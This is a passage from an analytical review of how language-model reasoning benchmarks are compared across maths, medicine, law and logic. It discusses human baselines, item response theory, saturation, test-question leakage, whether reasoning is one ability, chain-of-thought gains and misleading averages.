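One way to allow for difficulty is to compare a model with people who took the same test. Nananukul and Kejriwal list an expert score of 87% on the US MedQA questions and 90% on MedMCQA. The best of their 14 models scored 94.7% on MedQA, about 8 points above the experts, and 83.8% on MedMCQA, about 6 points below them.

However, the human figures come from earlier work, and the experts did not sit the test alongside the models. A human score is hard to interpret without knowing who took the test and how. For MedXpertQA, Zuo and colleagues report 42.6% for medical students and trainees preparing for licensing exams. Most questions have at least 500 recorded answers, so the figure rests on a lot of data. But those people answered the original questions, before the team reworded them and expanded the text questions to ten options. Zuo and colleagues expect these changes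 to make little difference to people, which seems doubtful because guesses are less likely to be right with ten options. The team also selected questions partly because people had got them wrong, so the 42.6% can't be compared with the 87% on MedQA as if the same kind of people had taken both.

Raw scores are hard to compare even between editions of one exam. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), which presents a model specialised in Japanese law, scores the multiple-choice papers of the Japanese bar exam by the justice ministry's own rules, including partial credit. On the 2026 paper, human takers averaged 118.1 out of 175 points, and successful candidates averaged 126.2. The pass mark was 93 in 2024, 81 in 2025 and 99 in 2026, so a candidate with 95 points could have passed in either of the first two years but would have failed in the third.

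LEXam has no record of student scores, because the Zurich faculty's rules prevented Fan and colleagues from using students' results, and students never saw the recombined multiple-choice items. The team instead tested two people on 30 four-option questions about Swiss law. A Bachelor's student got 60% and a jurist with doctoral-level training got 80%, a difference of six questions. The 95% intervals are roughly 42% to 75% for the student and 63% to 90% for the jurist, counting only the uncertainty from the small number of questions. Testing one person from each group also can't show how much students or jurists vary. The result suggests that legal training helps, but it is not a human baseline for LEXam as a whole and can't be compared with scores on the 16-option items.

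Fan and colleagues had people answer some of the open questions but rejected a direct comparison with models. Law students write short answers under time pressure, and the team designed its grading prompt for the longer answers that models produce. The set also covers more than a hundred courses, far more than any student takes.

Even with perfect human data, an evaluator would have to choose a reference group, and whether Qwen3-8B is better at maths than at law depends on that choice. The model is exceptional at law and only good at arithmetic compared with 13-year-olds, who know no Swiss law, but it is ordinary at arithmetic and probably weak at law compared with Swiss lawyers, who can all do arithmetic.

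### Item response theory

Item response theory, a set of statistical models from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. In its two-parameter form, the probability of a correct answer is

*P*(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. The discrimination sets how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers. For a test-taker one unit above a question's difficulty, the probability is 62% if *a* is 0.5 and 88% if *a* is 2.

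To apply the formula to Qwen3-8B in a simplified example, suppose that *a* is 1 for every question and that all questions within a set are equally difficult. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, so Qwen3-8B's ability can be set to 0. A difficulty of −3.66 for GSM8K then gives an accuracy of 1/(1 + exp(−3.66)) = 97%, and a difficulty of 0.15 for LEXam gives 46%. The same ability produces both scores, so the gap between them does not require a special strength in maths.

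Phi-4-mini's 26% on LEXam corresponds to an ability of −0.91. The formula then predicts 94% on GSM8K, a gap of 68 points. This is 17 points wider than Qwen3-8B's gap, even though the example assumes that neither model has a particular strength in either subject. A weaker model can show a wider gap because lower ability reduces accuracy only slightly on an easy set but much more on a hard one.

Phi-4-mini scored 97% on GSM8K against a predicted 94%, which is slight evidence that it is relatively better at arithmetic. If discarded responses count as wrong, the ability estimated from LEXam is still −0.91, but the predicted GSM8K score becomes 85% and the actual score 82%. The difference is then small enough to be noise, so there is no longer evidence that the model is relatively better at arithmetic.

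#### What a common scale requires

To put the questions of two sets on one scale, an evaluator needs a link between them, such as models that take both sets or, when the test-takers differ, shared questions called anchor items. Suppose one laboratory's models average 90% on set A and another's average 50% on set B. Set B may be harder, or the second laboratory's models may be weaker. The formula fits both explanations equally well, because raising the abilities of one laboratory's models and the difficulties of the questions they took by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged.

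Work on translated benchmarks shows how anchoring works. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits separate difficulties to each language version of MMLU and of MGSM, the multilingual maths set. For each language, it uses the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varies least across languages to align the scale with English, then looks for other questions that have become harder or easier. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) makes the stronger assumption that a question is equally difficult in every language, so comparing a model's log-odds of success (the logarithm of the odds) on one question in two languages cancels the difficulty. Neither method can be used to compare maths with law, because both rely on versions of the same question, and a question about a tenant's rights has no maths version.

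In RMCB, the same six models answered GSM8K and LEXam, but putting the two sets on a common scale still requires that a single ability lies behind success on both. As *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out, the two-parameter item response model predicts that a language model with higher ability is more likely to answer any given question correctly. The paper's alternative also gives each language model and each question a position on a map, and a language model does better on questions near it. This describes language models with uneven performance more accurately, but it no longer gives a single ranking.

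If one ability covers both maths and law, it makes no sense to say that a model reasons better in maths than in law, because there are not two abilities to compare. If maths and law draw on separate abilities, each is measured from its own arbitrary zero. An evaluator could add 1 to every model's legal ability and to the difficulty of every legal question without changing any prediction, yet Qwen3-8B's legal ability might then exceed its mathematical one. The evaluator can therefore make only relative statements, for example that a model ranks higher among the six in maths than in law. Whether one ability is enough to describe language models is a separate question.

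### Saturated sets

Difficulty also changes with time, because a set that is hard for one year's models can be too easy for the next year's. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published for their own models on 52 benchmarks. At least one model had reached 80% on 27 of them. Of the other 25, 15 had come out in 2025 and 8 in 2024. The 80% threshold is low, since a benchmark can still separate models that score above it, but companies tended to stop reporting a benchmark once their models did well on it.

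The table gives figures for the six sets, using the 16-option multiple-choice items for LEXam and the US questions for MedQA.

| Question set | Recent accuracies | Does it still separate strong models? |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-mini: 97% each | No |
| MedQA | Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna: 94.7% each; DeepSeek V4 Pro: 94.4%; DeepSeek V4 Flash: 94.0% | No, but it separates smaller models |
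| LEXam | GPT-5.2: 52.5%; Claude Sonnet 4.6: 52.4%; Qwen3.5-plus: 43.8% | Yes |
| ReClor | Qwen3-8B: 93%; Qwen3-14B: 94% | Probably not |
| LogiQA | Qwen3-8B: 75%; Qwen3-14B: 74% | Unclear |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | Qwen3-8B: 81%; Qwen3-14B: 79% | Unclear, and errors in the key leave limited room |

If RMCB's small models score 97% on GSM8K and over 90% on ReClor, stronger models have little room to improve on those sets. Small models' scores on LogiQA and CommonsenseQA 2.0 don't show how much room the best models have. Official figures are unlikely to help, because Deveci and Ataman list LogiQA, ReClor and CommonsenseQA 2.0 among the benchmarks that none of the three companies used.

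MedQA is saturated only for the strongest models. Nananukul and Kejriwal's six larger models score within 6 points of one another, and the confidence intervals of the top four overlap. Their smaller models range from 67% to 94%, so MedQA can still help a hospital choose a model to run on its own computers.

LEXam's 16-option items leave the most room for improvement. The best two models score about 52%, and most non-reasoning models score below 20%. The top two results date from early 2026 or before, so newer models may well have scored higher. The items distinguish strong models from weaker ones, but not GPT-5.2 from Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose scores differ by a tenth of a point with standard errors of around a point.

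Including a saturated set in an average makes models look more alike. In RMCB, Qwen3-8B's set-averaged lead over Phi-4-mini is 21.0 points with GSM8K and 23.2 points without it. If five of ten sets were like GSM8K, a 10-point gap on the other five would shrink to about 5 points in the average. A saturated set also raises every model's average. A model that scored 97% on GSM8K, 95% on MedQA and 52% on LEXam would average 81%, which could be mistaken for solid competence in all three fields.

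The same thing happens within a set. Across four medical benchmarks with 3,076 questions, twelve of the models Nananukul and Kejriwal tested all answered the same 47% of the questions correctly and all missed the same 3.5%. Only the remaining questions, roughly half, affect how these models rank.

### Leaked questions

A model can also score highly because it saw the questions in training. Early tests for this focused on GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues list two of the best-known variants: GSM1k, which consists of new problems written in the style of GSM8K, and GSM-Symbolic, which turns GSM8K problems into templates and changes the names and numbers. A model that can do the arithmetic should score about as well on these as on the original, so a drop suggests that it had partly learned the original questions.

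Later studies tested for memorization more directly. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 80% of the text of each problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, and the model still answered 63.8% correctly. The missing text may not always matter, or the model may guess it, but a rate that high is hard to explain without some familiarity with the problems.

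*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applied a contamination test to small open models and used Pythia-1.4B, whose training text predates GSM8K, as a control. Pythia scored 1.3% on the test and Falcon3-3B-Instruct scored 78.1%. Every model scored zero on GSM8K+, a variant that keeps the wording but redefines the arithmetic operators. The paper concludes that the models solve many of the original problems from memory. The contamination test is good evidence that the text of GSM8K was in their training data, but a model may still work out a problem it has seen.

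*DCR* (2025) deliberately exposed models to GSM8K to study the effect of leakage. Its researchers suspect that smaller models gained mainly from practice on the roughly 7,500 varied training problems, and that models with 7 billion or more parameters relied more on memory when they saw the 1,320 test problems.

#### Medicine and law

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested whether models could reconstruct medical questions from their options, which gives an idea of how much familiarity could matter in medicine. Models scored 7.4 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct than on the others, and the gap was 14.5 points when they had to answer without options. The best model could reconstruct about 27% of the questions, so if memory caused the whole 7.4-point gap, it would have raised that model's multiple-choice score by about 2 points. The true effect could be smaller, because easy questions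 are probably easier both to answer and to reconstruct. It could also be larger, since a model may have seen a question that it can't reconstruct.

In law, models can recognise a famous case instead of reasoning about it. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested for this on CaseHOLD, a set built from published US court opinions, by replacing case names and citations with invented ones. The classifiers that the paper calls decision models could recognise many of the originals, but they lost only 0.5 to 2.2 points after the change, so their scores didn't depend on recognising the cases.

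Tax law gave a less reassuring result. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, studied SARA, a set of 376 cases about US tax rules, with a quiz that asks a model to pick the original wording of a case out of four versions, the other three being paraphrases, or to choose "none of the above". To allow for a preference for certain positions, the team first gave the quiz with paraphrases only, and then put the original where the model had rarely chosen. The measure of contamination is

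κ = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*)/(1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*),

where *p<sub>o</sub>* is how often the model picks the original and *p<sub>e</sub>* is how often it picked that position when no original was there. A model that goes from 10% to 40% gets κ = 0.33.

The team also wrote new cases by changing amounts such as salaries, and new rules by changing the numbers in the statutes. A program computed the correct tax each time, so no human expert had to work out the answers. Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that contamination partly inflates language models' scores on SARA and that the scores are unstable when cases or rules change.

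#### Unequal leakage between fields

If leakage raised all scores equally, a comparison of fields could survive it. But some fields have more of their exam questions on the web than others, and the effect on a comparison can be large. Suppose a model can solve 60% of new questions in both maths and law, and gets 95% of leaked questions right. If 40% of the maths questions and 5% of the law questions leaked, its measured accuracy is

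0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 95% = 74% in maths, and

0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 95% = 62% in law.

A 12-point gap appears even though the model is equally good at both. Leakage also makes it less reliable to compare gaps between models, such as Phi-4-mini's and Qwen3-8B's, because one model may have been trained more on GSM8K than the other.

Reddy M and Karmakar tried to measure how leakage varies by field. They searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and flagged those whose wording and correct answer both appeared in the results. They flagged 18.1% of questions in science, technology and mathematics, 12.7% in professional subjects such as law and medicine, and 10.3% in the humanities. They then had GPT-4o rewrite 100 other questions to refer to the main subject only indirectly. Average accuracy fell by 19.8 points in law and 5.1 points in mathematics.

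These two results fit together poorly, although Reddy M and Karmakar read them as agreeing. Science and mathematics had the most questions on the web, but rewriting the questions lowered accuracy far more in law than in mathematics. With about 17 questions per subject, the drop in law is three or four questions per model. Legal questions may also depend more on exact wording, so the rewritten ones could be harder. The study is reasonable evidence that leakage is uneven, but weak evidence about which field benefits most.

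One way to check whether a model has already seen the questions, without rewriting them, is to compare its scores on exams from before and after its training data ends. *XLaw-JP-27B* reports an untuned Qwen model's scores on Japanese bar exams by year and finds no advantage on the oldest ones. But the pass mark moved by 18 points between 2025 and 2026, which suggests that the exams vary in difficulty. A model could have gained several points from having seen an old exam and still show no advantage because that year's questions were harder.

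## Reasoning as one ability or several

An average score over maths, medicine, law and logic could measure a single reasoning ability, or it could just combine results on different tasks under rules the benchmark's designers chose. If it measures a single ability, two good benchmarks should agree. A combined score can be useful even if no such ability exists, just as people can use a decathlon score without believing in a single athletic ability. Researchers who conclude from a higher average that one model "reasons better" than another are assuming that the average measures a single ability.

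### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of what its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. Scores on two tests of the same trait should agree closely, and more closely than scores on tests of different traits. Training that strengthens the trait should raise scores on every test of it.

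Benchmarks for language models often fall short of this standard. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks and found recurring weaknesses in how their builders defined the ability being tested, chose the tasks and scored the answers. Only 16% of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

The two main weaknesses that Zhang and colleagues identify bear on construct validity, although they do not use the term. Benchmarks that share the label "reasoning" test very different things, and their builders seldom justify the conditions under which models must answer. The survey's own classification shows how loose the labels are. It places ReClor, where solvers judge everyday arguments, under "Logic and Proof" with sets that require machine-checkable proofs of theorems. It places BIG-Bench Hard under "Deduction",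 although that benchmark's 27 tasks include recommending films and spotting humorous edits to band names.

### The case for one ability

Models that do well on one question set usually do well on others. RMCB's six general sets cover school science, common sense, qualitative relationships and two kinds of logic, and six models answered all of them. Across these models, the correlation in accuracy between two sets ranges from 0.72 to 0.99 and averages 0.88 over the 15 pairs.

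Factor analysis is the standard way to ask whether one ability could produce such a pattern. It describes each test score, after putting all tests on a common scale, as

*x<sub>j</sub>* = λ<sub>j</sub>*g* + *e<sub>j</sub>*,

where *g* is a factor that all the tests share, λ<sub>j</sub> is the strength of test *j*'s link to it, and *e<sub>j</sub>* is whatever is specific to that test. Two tests then correlate at λ<sub>j</sub>λ<sub>k</sub>, and the factor accounts for a share λ<sub>j</sub>² of the variance in test *j*. If both links have a strength of 0.9, the tests correlate at 0.81. With *K* tests and an average correlation *r*, a single equally weighted component captures a share (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K* of all the variance. For RMCB's general sets, that is (1 + 5 × 0.88)/6, or about 90%.

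Studies with many more models have found similar patterns. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analysed 1,232 models from a public leaderboard and 88 from an older one, and found that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variance. *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-Like Capabilities in Large Language Models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used 591 models and 12 tests. It also found a strong general factor, and a smaller one linking tests of knowledge with tests of reading and writing. The research organisation Epoch AI assumes a single ability in its Capabilities Index, which uses a form of item response theory to estimate one score for each model from its results on dozens of benchmarks.

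Another kind of evidence is whether models fail on the same questions. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models*, introduced LogiEval, a collection of 6,235 logic questions from law-school, business-school, civil-service and other exams. They used the failures of a fairly small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to pick out a hard subset. The reasoning models they tested got about 80% of LogiEval right but averaged only 38% on that subset. This suggests that the models share weaknesses, although some of these questions may have wrong answer keys, which would make every model appear to fail on them.

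### Size, training data and the choice of models

Correlations across models don't show that a model uses one ability on all the tests. Among children aged four to twelve, height and vocabulary correlate strongly because both grow with age. Language models differ in size, amount of training data and the skill of their developers, and any of these could raise scores on both medicine and maths even if the two subjects use different abilities. In Ilić's study, size correlated with the general factor at 0.49, so it can account for about a quarter of the variance in that factor. The samples are also less varied than they look, because many models on public leaderboards are adaptations of the same few originals.

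The choice of models also affects how strongly scores on different benchmarks correlate. In RMCB, accuracies on LogiQA and on QuaRTz, a set of two-option questions about relationships such as "more pollutants mean poorer air", correlate at 0.72 across all six models. Without Phi-4-mini, the weakest on both sets, the correlation is 0.44. Without Magistral Small as well, it is −0.85. The last figure means little because the four remaining models score within about a point of one another on QuaRTz, but the drop shows that much of the common factor comes from the contrast between strong and weak models. A sample that includes both very weak and very strong models will almost always produce a large first factor.

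LogiEval tested seven leading reasoning models from early 2025, whose overall accuracies all fell between 78.7% and 81.4%. Across these models, accuracy on syllogisms and accuracy on "artificial language" questions, where the solver has to work out a code, correlate at −0.80. Grok 3 is the best of the seven on artificial language (92%) and the worst on syllogisms (52%), while QwQ-32B is the reverse (55% and 73%). The correlation is partly a selection effect, because when models have nearly the same total, a model that is ahead on one part has to be behind on another. Even so, someone choosing between these seven models would learn much more from the separate scores than from the total.

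Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and, unlike Ilić, found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The two results can be reconciled, since Ilić and Gignac also allowed for a narrower factor alongside their general one, and research on human intelligence has long combined a general factor with more specific abilities. In 2025, Epoch also found a second pattern in addition to its dominant one. This second pattern distinguished models, notably Anthropic's Claude models, that were strong at acting as agents and relatively weak at maths and vision.

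A common factor can be useful even if its cause is unknown. A buyer who knows a model's average on nine sets can probably make a fair guess at its accuracy on a tenth, as long as the model resembles those in the sample. The guess can still be badly wrong for a particular model, as with Magistral's 14% on GSM8K, whether the cause is the model or the way it was run. The factor cannot show that improving a model's maths will improve its legal reasoning.

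### Where written-out reasoning helps

If success on every question set depended on the same kind of step-by-step thinking, writing out the steps should help on all of them. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested this by combining results from more than 100 papers with new experiments on 14 models and 20 datasets. In the published results, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by about 14 points on symbolic tasks, 12 on maths and 7 on logic. The average gain on everything else was under 1 point. On MMLU, almost all the benefit came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

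That study predates today's reasoning models. More recently, Shen and Yao had Qwen models answer questions immediately and then again after reasoning at length. They report how often the immediate answers were wrong and, separately, the accuracy after reasoning. The table combines these figures on the assumption that both come from the same samples of questions.

| Question set | Model | Immediate answer | After reasoning | Gain (points) |
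|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-8B | 47.7% | 71.4% | 23.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3, 80 billion parameters | 58.6% | 76.9% | 18.3 |
| DetectBench | Qwen3-8B | 56.5% | 68.5% | 12.0 |
| MuSR | Qwen3-8B | 58.0% | 60.0% | 2.0 |
| MuSR | Qwen3, 80 billion parameters | 62.5% | 66.0% | 3.5 |

The large gains on MMLU-Pro fit the older pattern, because many of its questions require a calculation. The small gains on MuSR are more surprising, because its questions are about long stories, such as murder mysteries in which the solver has to combine clues, and most people would call that reasoning. In a sample of about 200 questions, gains that small could be noise. After reasoning, Qwen3-8B repeated 62% of its wrong immediate answers on MuSR, compared with 26% on MMLU-Pro. MuSR's shorter lists of options make repeated errors more likely, but the gap is wide. These models seem to gain most from written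 reasoning when each step has a definite result that the next step can use, as in a calculation.

Medical questions are less clear-cut. In *To Reason or Not to*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) let two small non-reasoning models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, decide for each question whether to write out their reasoning. They compared this with having the same models reason on every question, using four medical question sets.

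| Question set | Llama, always reasoning | Llama, choosing | Qwen, always reasoning | Qwen, choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, US questions (1,273) | 64.7% | 64.0% | 57.1% | 54.6% |
| MedMCQA (4,183) | 58.3% | 56.7% | 52.5% | 52.7% |
| HeadQA, Spanish exams (244) | 70.9% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 71.7% |
| PubMedQA (500) | 74.8% | 72.8% | 73.2% | 72.8% |

The largest loss was 2.9 points. Qwen gained 5.7 points on HeadQA, though that set has only 244 questions. On PubMedQA, whose questions ask what a research abstract concludes, Qwen wrote 47% fewer tokens and answered two fewer of the 500 questions correctly. This suggests much of its written reasoning there did not help it answer correctly.

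The experiment doesn't measure how much reasoning helps on medical questions in general, because Zhan and colleagues did not include a version that never reasoned. Llama saved only 8% of its tokens on the US MedQA questions, so it probably still reasoned at length on most of them, which would make sense because nearly every question describes a case. In a second experiment, which fixed the length of Qwen's reasoning in advance, accuracy rose as the reasoning lengthened to about 200 to 300 words and then fell.

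If the gain from reasoning depends on the kind of question, a suite's average gain depends on its mix of question sets. Adding long reasoning to a model will then produce a much larger average improvement on a suite that is half mathematics than on one that is half story comprehension.

### Two logic sets, two accuracies

Two sets with the same label can also give very different results. ReClor and LogiQA both consist of four-option logic questions from aptitude tests, yet LG's EXAONE-Deep-32B got 84% on ReClor and 53% on LogiQA in RMCB. The other models' results greatly weaken what would otherwise look like strong evidence that "logic" is not a single ability.

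| Model | ReClor | LogiQA | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 93.5% | 75.4% | 18.1 | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.8% | 74.2% | 19.6 | 1.66 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.4% | 69.5% | 23.8 | 1.82 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 84.4% | 52.9% | 31.5 | 1.57 |
| Magistral Small | 76.8% | 52.8% | 24.0 | 1.08 |
| Phi-4-mini | 56.5% | 44.5% | 12.0 | 0.48 |

All six models do better on ReClor, so LogiQA is harder for models of this kind, and that difference in difficulty can be explained without a second ability. Measuring in percentage points exaggerates EXAONE's gap between the two benchmarks, because accuracy has less room to move near 100%. Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, correct for this. In the simplest form of item response theory, if one logical ability determined performance on both benchmarks, every model would have the same log-odds gap. EXAONE's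 gap of 1.57 is almost the same as Qwen3-8B's 1.54.

Phi-4-mini and Magistral don't fit this simplest version, but their smaller gaps would follow if ReClor's questions separated strong models from weak ones more sharply than LogiQA's do. This would not explain why EXAONE and Magistral have the same accuracy on LogiQA but EXAONE is 7.6 points ahead on ReClor, a difference of about four standard errors. EXAONE may be better at judging arguments, or better at using the clues in ReClor's answer options. The unusual penalty on repeated words in Magistral's settings may also have contributed. Across the six models, accuracies on the two sets correlate at 0.89, so models that do well on one set tend to do well on the other, although the scores differ in level.

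LogiEval offers better evidence that logic has several parts, because the models it tests do badly on different parts. Its 308 syllogism questions give each model's accuracy a standard error of under 3 points, and the models' scores on them span 22 points. The models also rank differently across LogiEval's four broad types of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 has the highest accuracy on deduction (78%) but the lowest on abduction (inferring the best explanation), where it scores 77% against 88% for OpenAI's o4-mini. More than half of LogiEval's questions are textual entailment, in which the solver decides whether a conclusion follows from a text, so overall accuracy mostly reflects that format.

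### RMCB's confidence estimators

Researchers also use suites to show that a method works, and a method's average gain raises the same question as a model's average accuracy. In RMCB, Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared confidence estimators on two main measures.

The first, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures ranking. It is the probability that an estimator gives a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The second, expected calibration error (ECE), measures whether the stated probabilities are accurate. The evaluator sorts responses into bins by confidence and computes

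ECE = Σ<sub>b</sub> (*n<sub>b</sub>*/*N*) |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − confidence<sub>b</sub>|,

where *n<sub>b</sub>* of the *N* responses fall in bin *b*. If an estimator gives 100 responses a confidence of 80% and only 70 are right, that bin has an error of 0.10. The two measures can come apart. An estimator that gives every response a confidence of 74% is perfectly calibrated for a model that is right 74% of the time, but it can't tell any right answer from a wrong one.

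No estimator came first on both measures. ETTIN, a small language model that processes the whole response as text, had the best AUROC, 0.672. ETTIN-HGA, the same model with an added layer that represents the stages of the response, had the best ECE, 0.148. Khanmohammadi and colleagues call this a persistent trade-off between ranking and calibration.

Their averages give that claim little support. ETTIN-HGA was, for practical purposes, the best at both ranking and calibration. Its AUROC of 0.670 was only 0.002 below the best, while results for a single estimator varied by 0.03 or more between language models. Among the ten estimators in the main results, those that ranked answers better were mostly also better calibrated, with a correlation of 0.80. There is better evidence for a trade-off in the early trials, where the team reports that tuning estimators for ranking alone often produced very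 poor calibration. In the main experiments they tuned for a mixture of the two, which may have hidden the conflict.

Calibration varied much more between question sets than between the leading estimators. When ETTIN judged QwQ-32B's answers, its ECE averaged 0.171 over the six test sets, with a standard deviation of 0.19. Confidence followed accuracy fairly well on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. On MedMCQA, confidence gave almost no information about accuracy, whichever estimator produced it.

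That MedMCQA result probably reflects the answer key more than the estimators, since all six of RMCB's models scored close to chance there. Difficulty is an even less likely explanation given Zhan and colleagues' results, in which two older and weaker models got 58% and 53% on another portion of the same collection. If RMCB's labels for MedMCQA are meaningless, every estimator's true AUROC there is about 0.5. ETTIN's average over the other five sets would then be (6 × 0.672 − 0.5)/5, or 0.71, so including MedMCQA would have reduced its measured advantage over guessing by about a sixth.

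### A small average gain with large changes underneath

An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. *Everything in Moderation* (Xu and Zheng, 2026) studies mid-training, an extra stage between a model's general training on text and the final stages that teach it to answer questions. Xu and Zheng mid-trained versions of Qwen3-8B-Base on different mixtures of five kinds of rule-based puzzle, then put each version through the same final stages. The table shows how much each mixture changed accuracy, in points, compared with the same final stages and no mid-training.

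| Kind of puzzle | Balanced mixture (20% each) | Mixture dominated by ciphers (72%) | Mixture chosen from earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphers | +4.0 | +2.4 | −5.0 |
| Invented operations | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.2 |
| Formal logic | +1.6 | −2.4 | +16.7 |
| Counterfactuals | −3.2 | +1.2 | +6.4 |
| Constraint puzzles | +4.8 | −2.0 | +3.9 |
| Average | +0.8 | +0.6 | +4.4 |

The balanced and cipher-heavy mixtures had different effects on every kind of puzzle, and on four of the five they moved accuracy in opposite directions. These differences don't show up in the averages, where the two mixtures look equally useless. Each figure is a mean over five training runs, and the runs varied by about 1.5 to 3.5 points, so a change of 3 points could be due to chance. The balanced mixture's gain on constraint puzzles is about five standard errors and is very probably real.

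These results also bear on whether the five kinds of puzzle draw on one ability. When mid-training included no invented operations or counterfactual puzzles, accuracy fell from 60% to 33% on the first and from 84% to 46% on the second, before the final stages restored it. A control with ordinary web text showed that part of the fall was a general effect of further training. Xu and Zheng then tried to even out the five kinds by giving each version more practice on whatever it had seen least. Practice raised accuracy in 116 of 120 cases, but by their 5-point criterion it closed none of the 240 gaps between kinds. A single shared skill should have produced more transfer. However, the puzzles all come from one benchmark, whose designers gave each kind its own self-contained rules, which makes transfer less likely than between, say, two fields of medicine.

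### When a method's gains support a general claim

Researchers who report an average gain over several question sets usually want to claim that their method improves reasoning, not just accuracy on those sets. A simple check is to remove the set with the largest gain and recompute the average.

| Method and model | Sets | Average gain (points) | Largest gain on one set | Average gain without that set | Sets with a loss |
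|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training to reason in graphs, Llama-3.3-70B (Chen and colleagues) | 5 | 17.7 | 38.0 (AIW) | 12.7 | 0 |
| Mid-training on the chosen mixture, Qwen3-8B-Base (Xu and Zheng) | 5 | 4.4 | 16.7 (formal logic) | 1.3 | 2 |
| Asking other models when answers conflict, Qwen3-8B (Shen and Yao) | 7 | 2.4 | 4.7 (MuSiQue) | 2.1 | 1 |

About three-quarters of Xu and Zheng's gain comes from the formal logic set, and accuracy on ciphers fell by 5 points, more than three standard errors. The result supports the claim that this mixture is good for formal logic, but not a claim about reasoning in general. Xu and Zheng call the mixture exploratory, since they chose it using results from the same experiments.

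Shen and Yao's average gain is the smallest of the three but the most widely spread across question sets. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose on six of the seven sets, all except MATH, where it was already 98% and had little room to improve. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained on the same six sets and was unchanged on MATH. Shen and Yao count this as a success in 12 of 14 settings, but both models answered the same seven sets, so these are not 14 independent tests. If a method had no effect and each set were equally likely to show a rise or a fall, six or more rises out of seven would happen about 6% of the time. Most of the gains on individual sets are also small, and the one on DetectBench amounts to three questions.

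The consistent gains are fair evidence that the method works on many kinds of question answering, but they don't show why it works. The method's three helper models include DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much newer model than Qwen3-8B, so part of the gain may come from asking a stronger model on the doubtful questions. When Shen and Yao replaced the helpers with three copies of Qwen3-8B, accuracy on those questions fell by 5 points on MuSR and by 30 to 35 points on two sets that require linking several facts. This rules out repeated attempts as the explanation, but doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the helpers' variety and how much from their strength.

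Chen and colleagues' gain is large by any measure, and no set showed a loss, but this is weak support for their claim that the model learned a better way to reason. The model trained on LogiQA questions, yet it gained least on the two sets most like them, LogiQA itself and AR-LSAT (logic puzzles from the law school admission test). Its gain on AR-LSAT was 0.4 points, or one question out of 230. The largest gain was on AIW, which consists of variations on a single short puzzle about how many sisters a girl's brother has, so a model can improve enormously on it by learning one thing. AIW and MathQA together account for three-quarters of the total gain, and part of the gain on MathQA may only reflect a better answer format.

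The choice of sets can also make a method that lowers average accuracy appear to raise it. Shen and Yao tested DEER, an existing method that stops a model's reasoning early once it seems confident. With Qwen3-8B, DEER raised accuracy by about 1 point on each of three sets: GPQA-Diamond, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSR. A team that tested only those three could have reported a small, consistent improvement with less computation. Accuracy fell on the other four sets, by as much as 7 points on MuSiQue, and the average over all seven was 1.9 points lower than with full reasoning.
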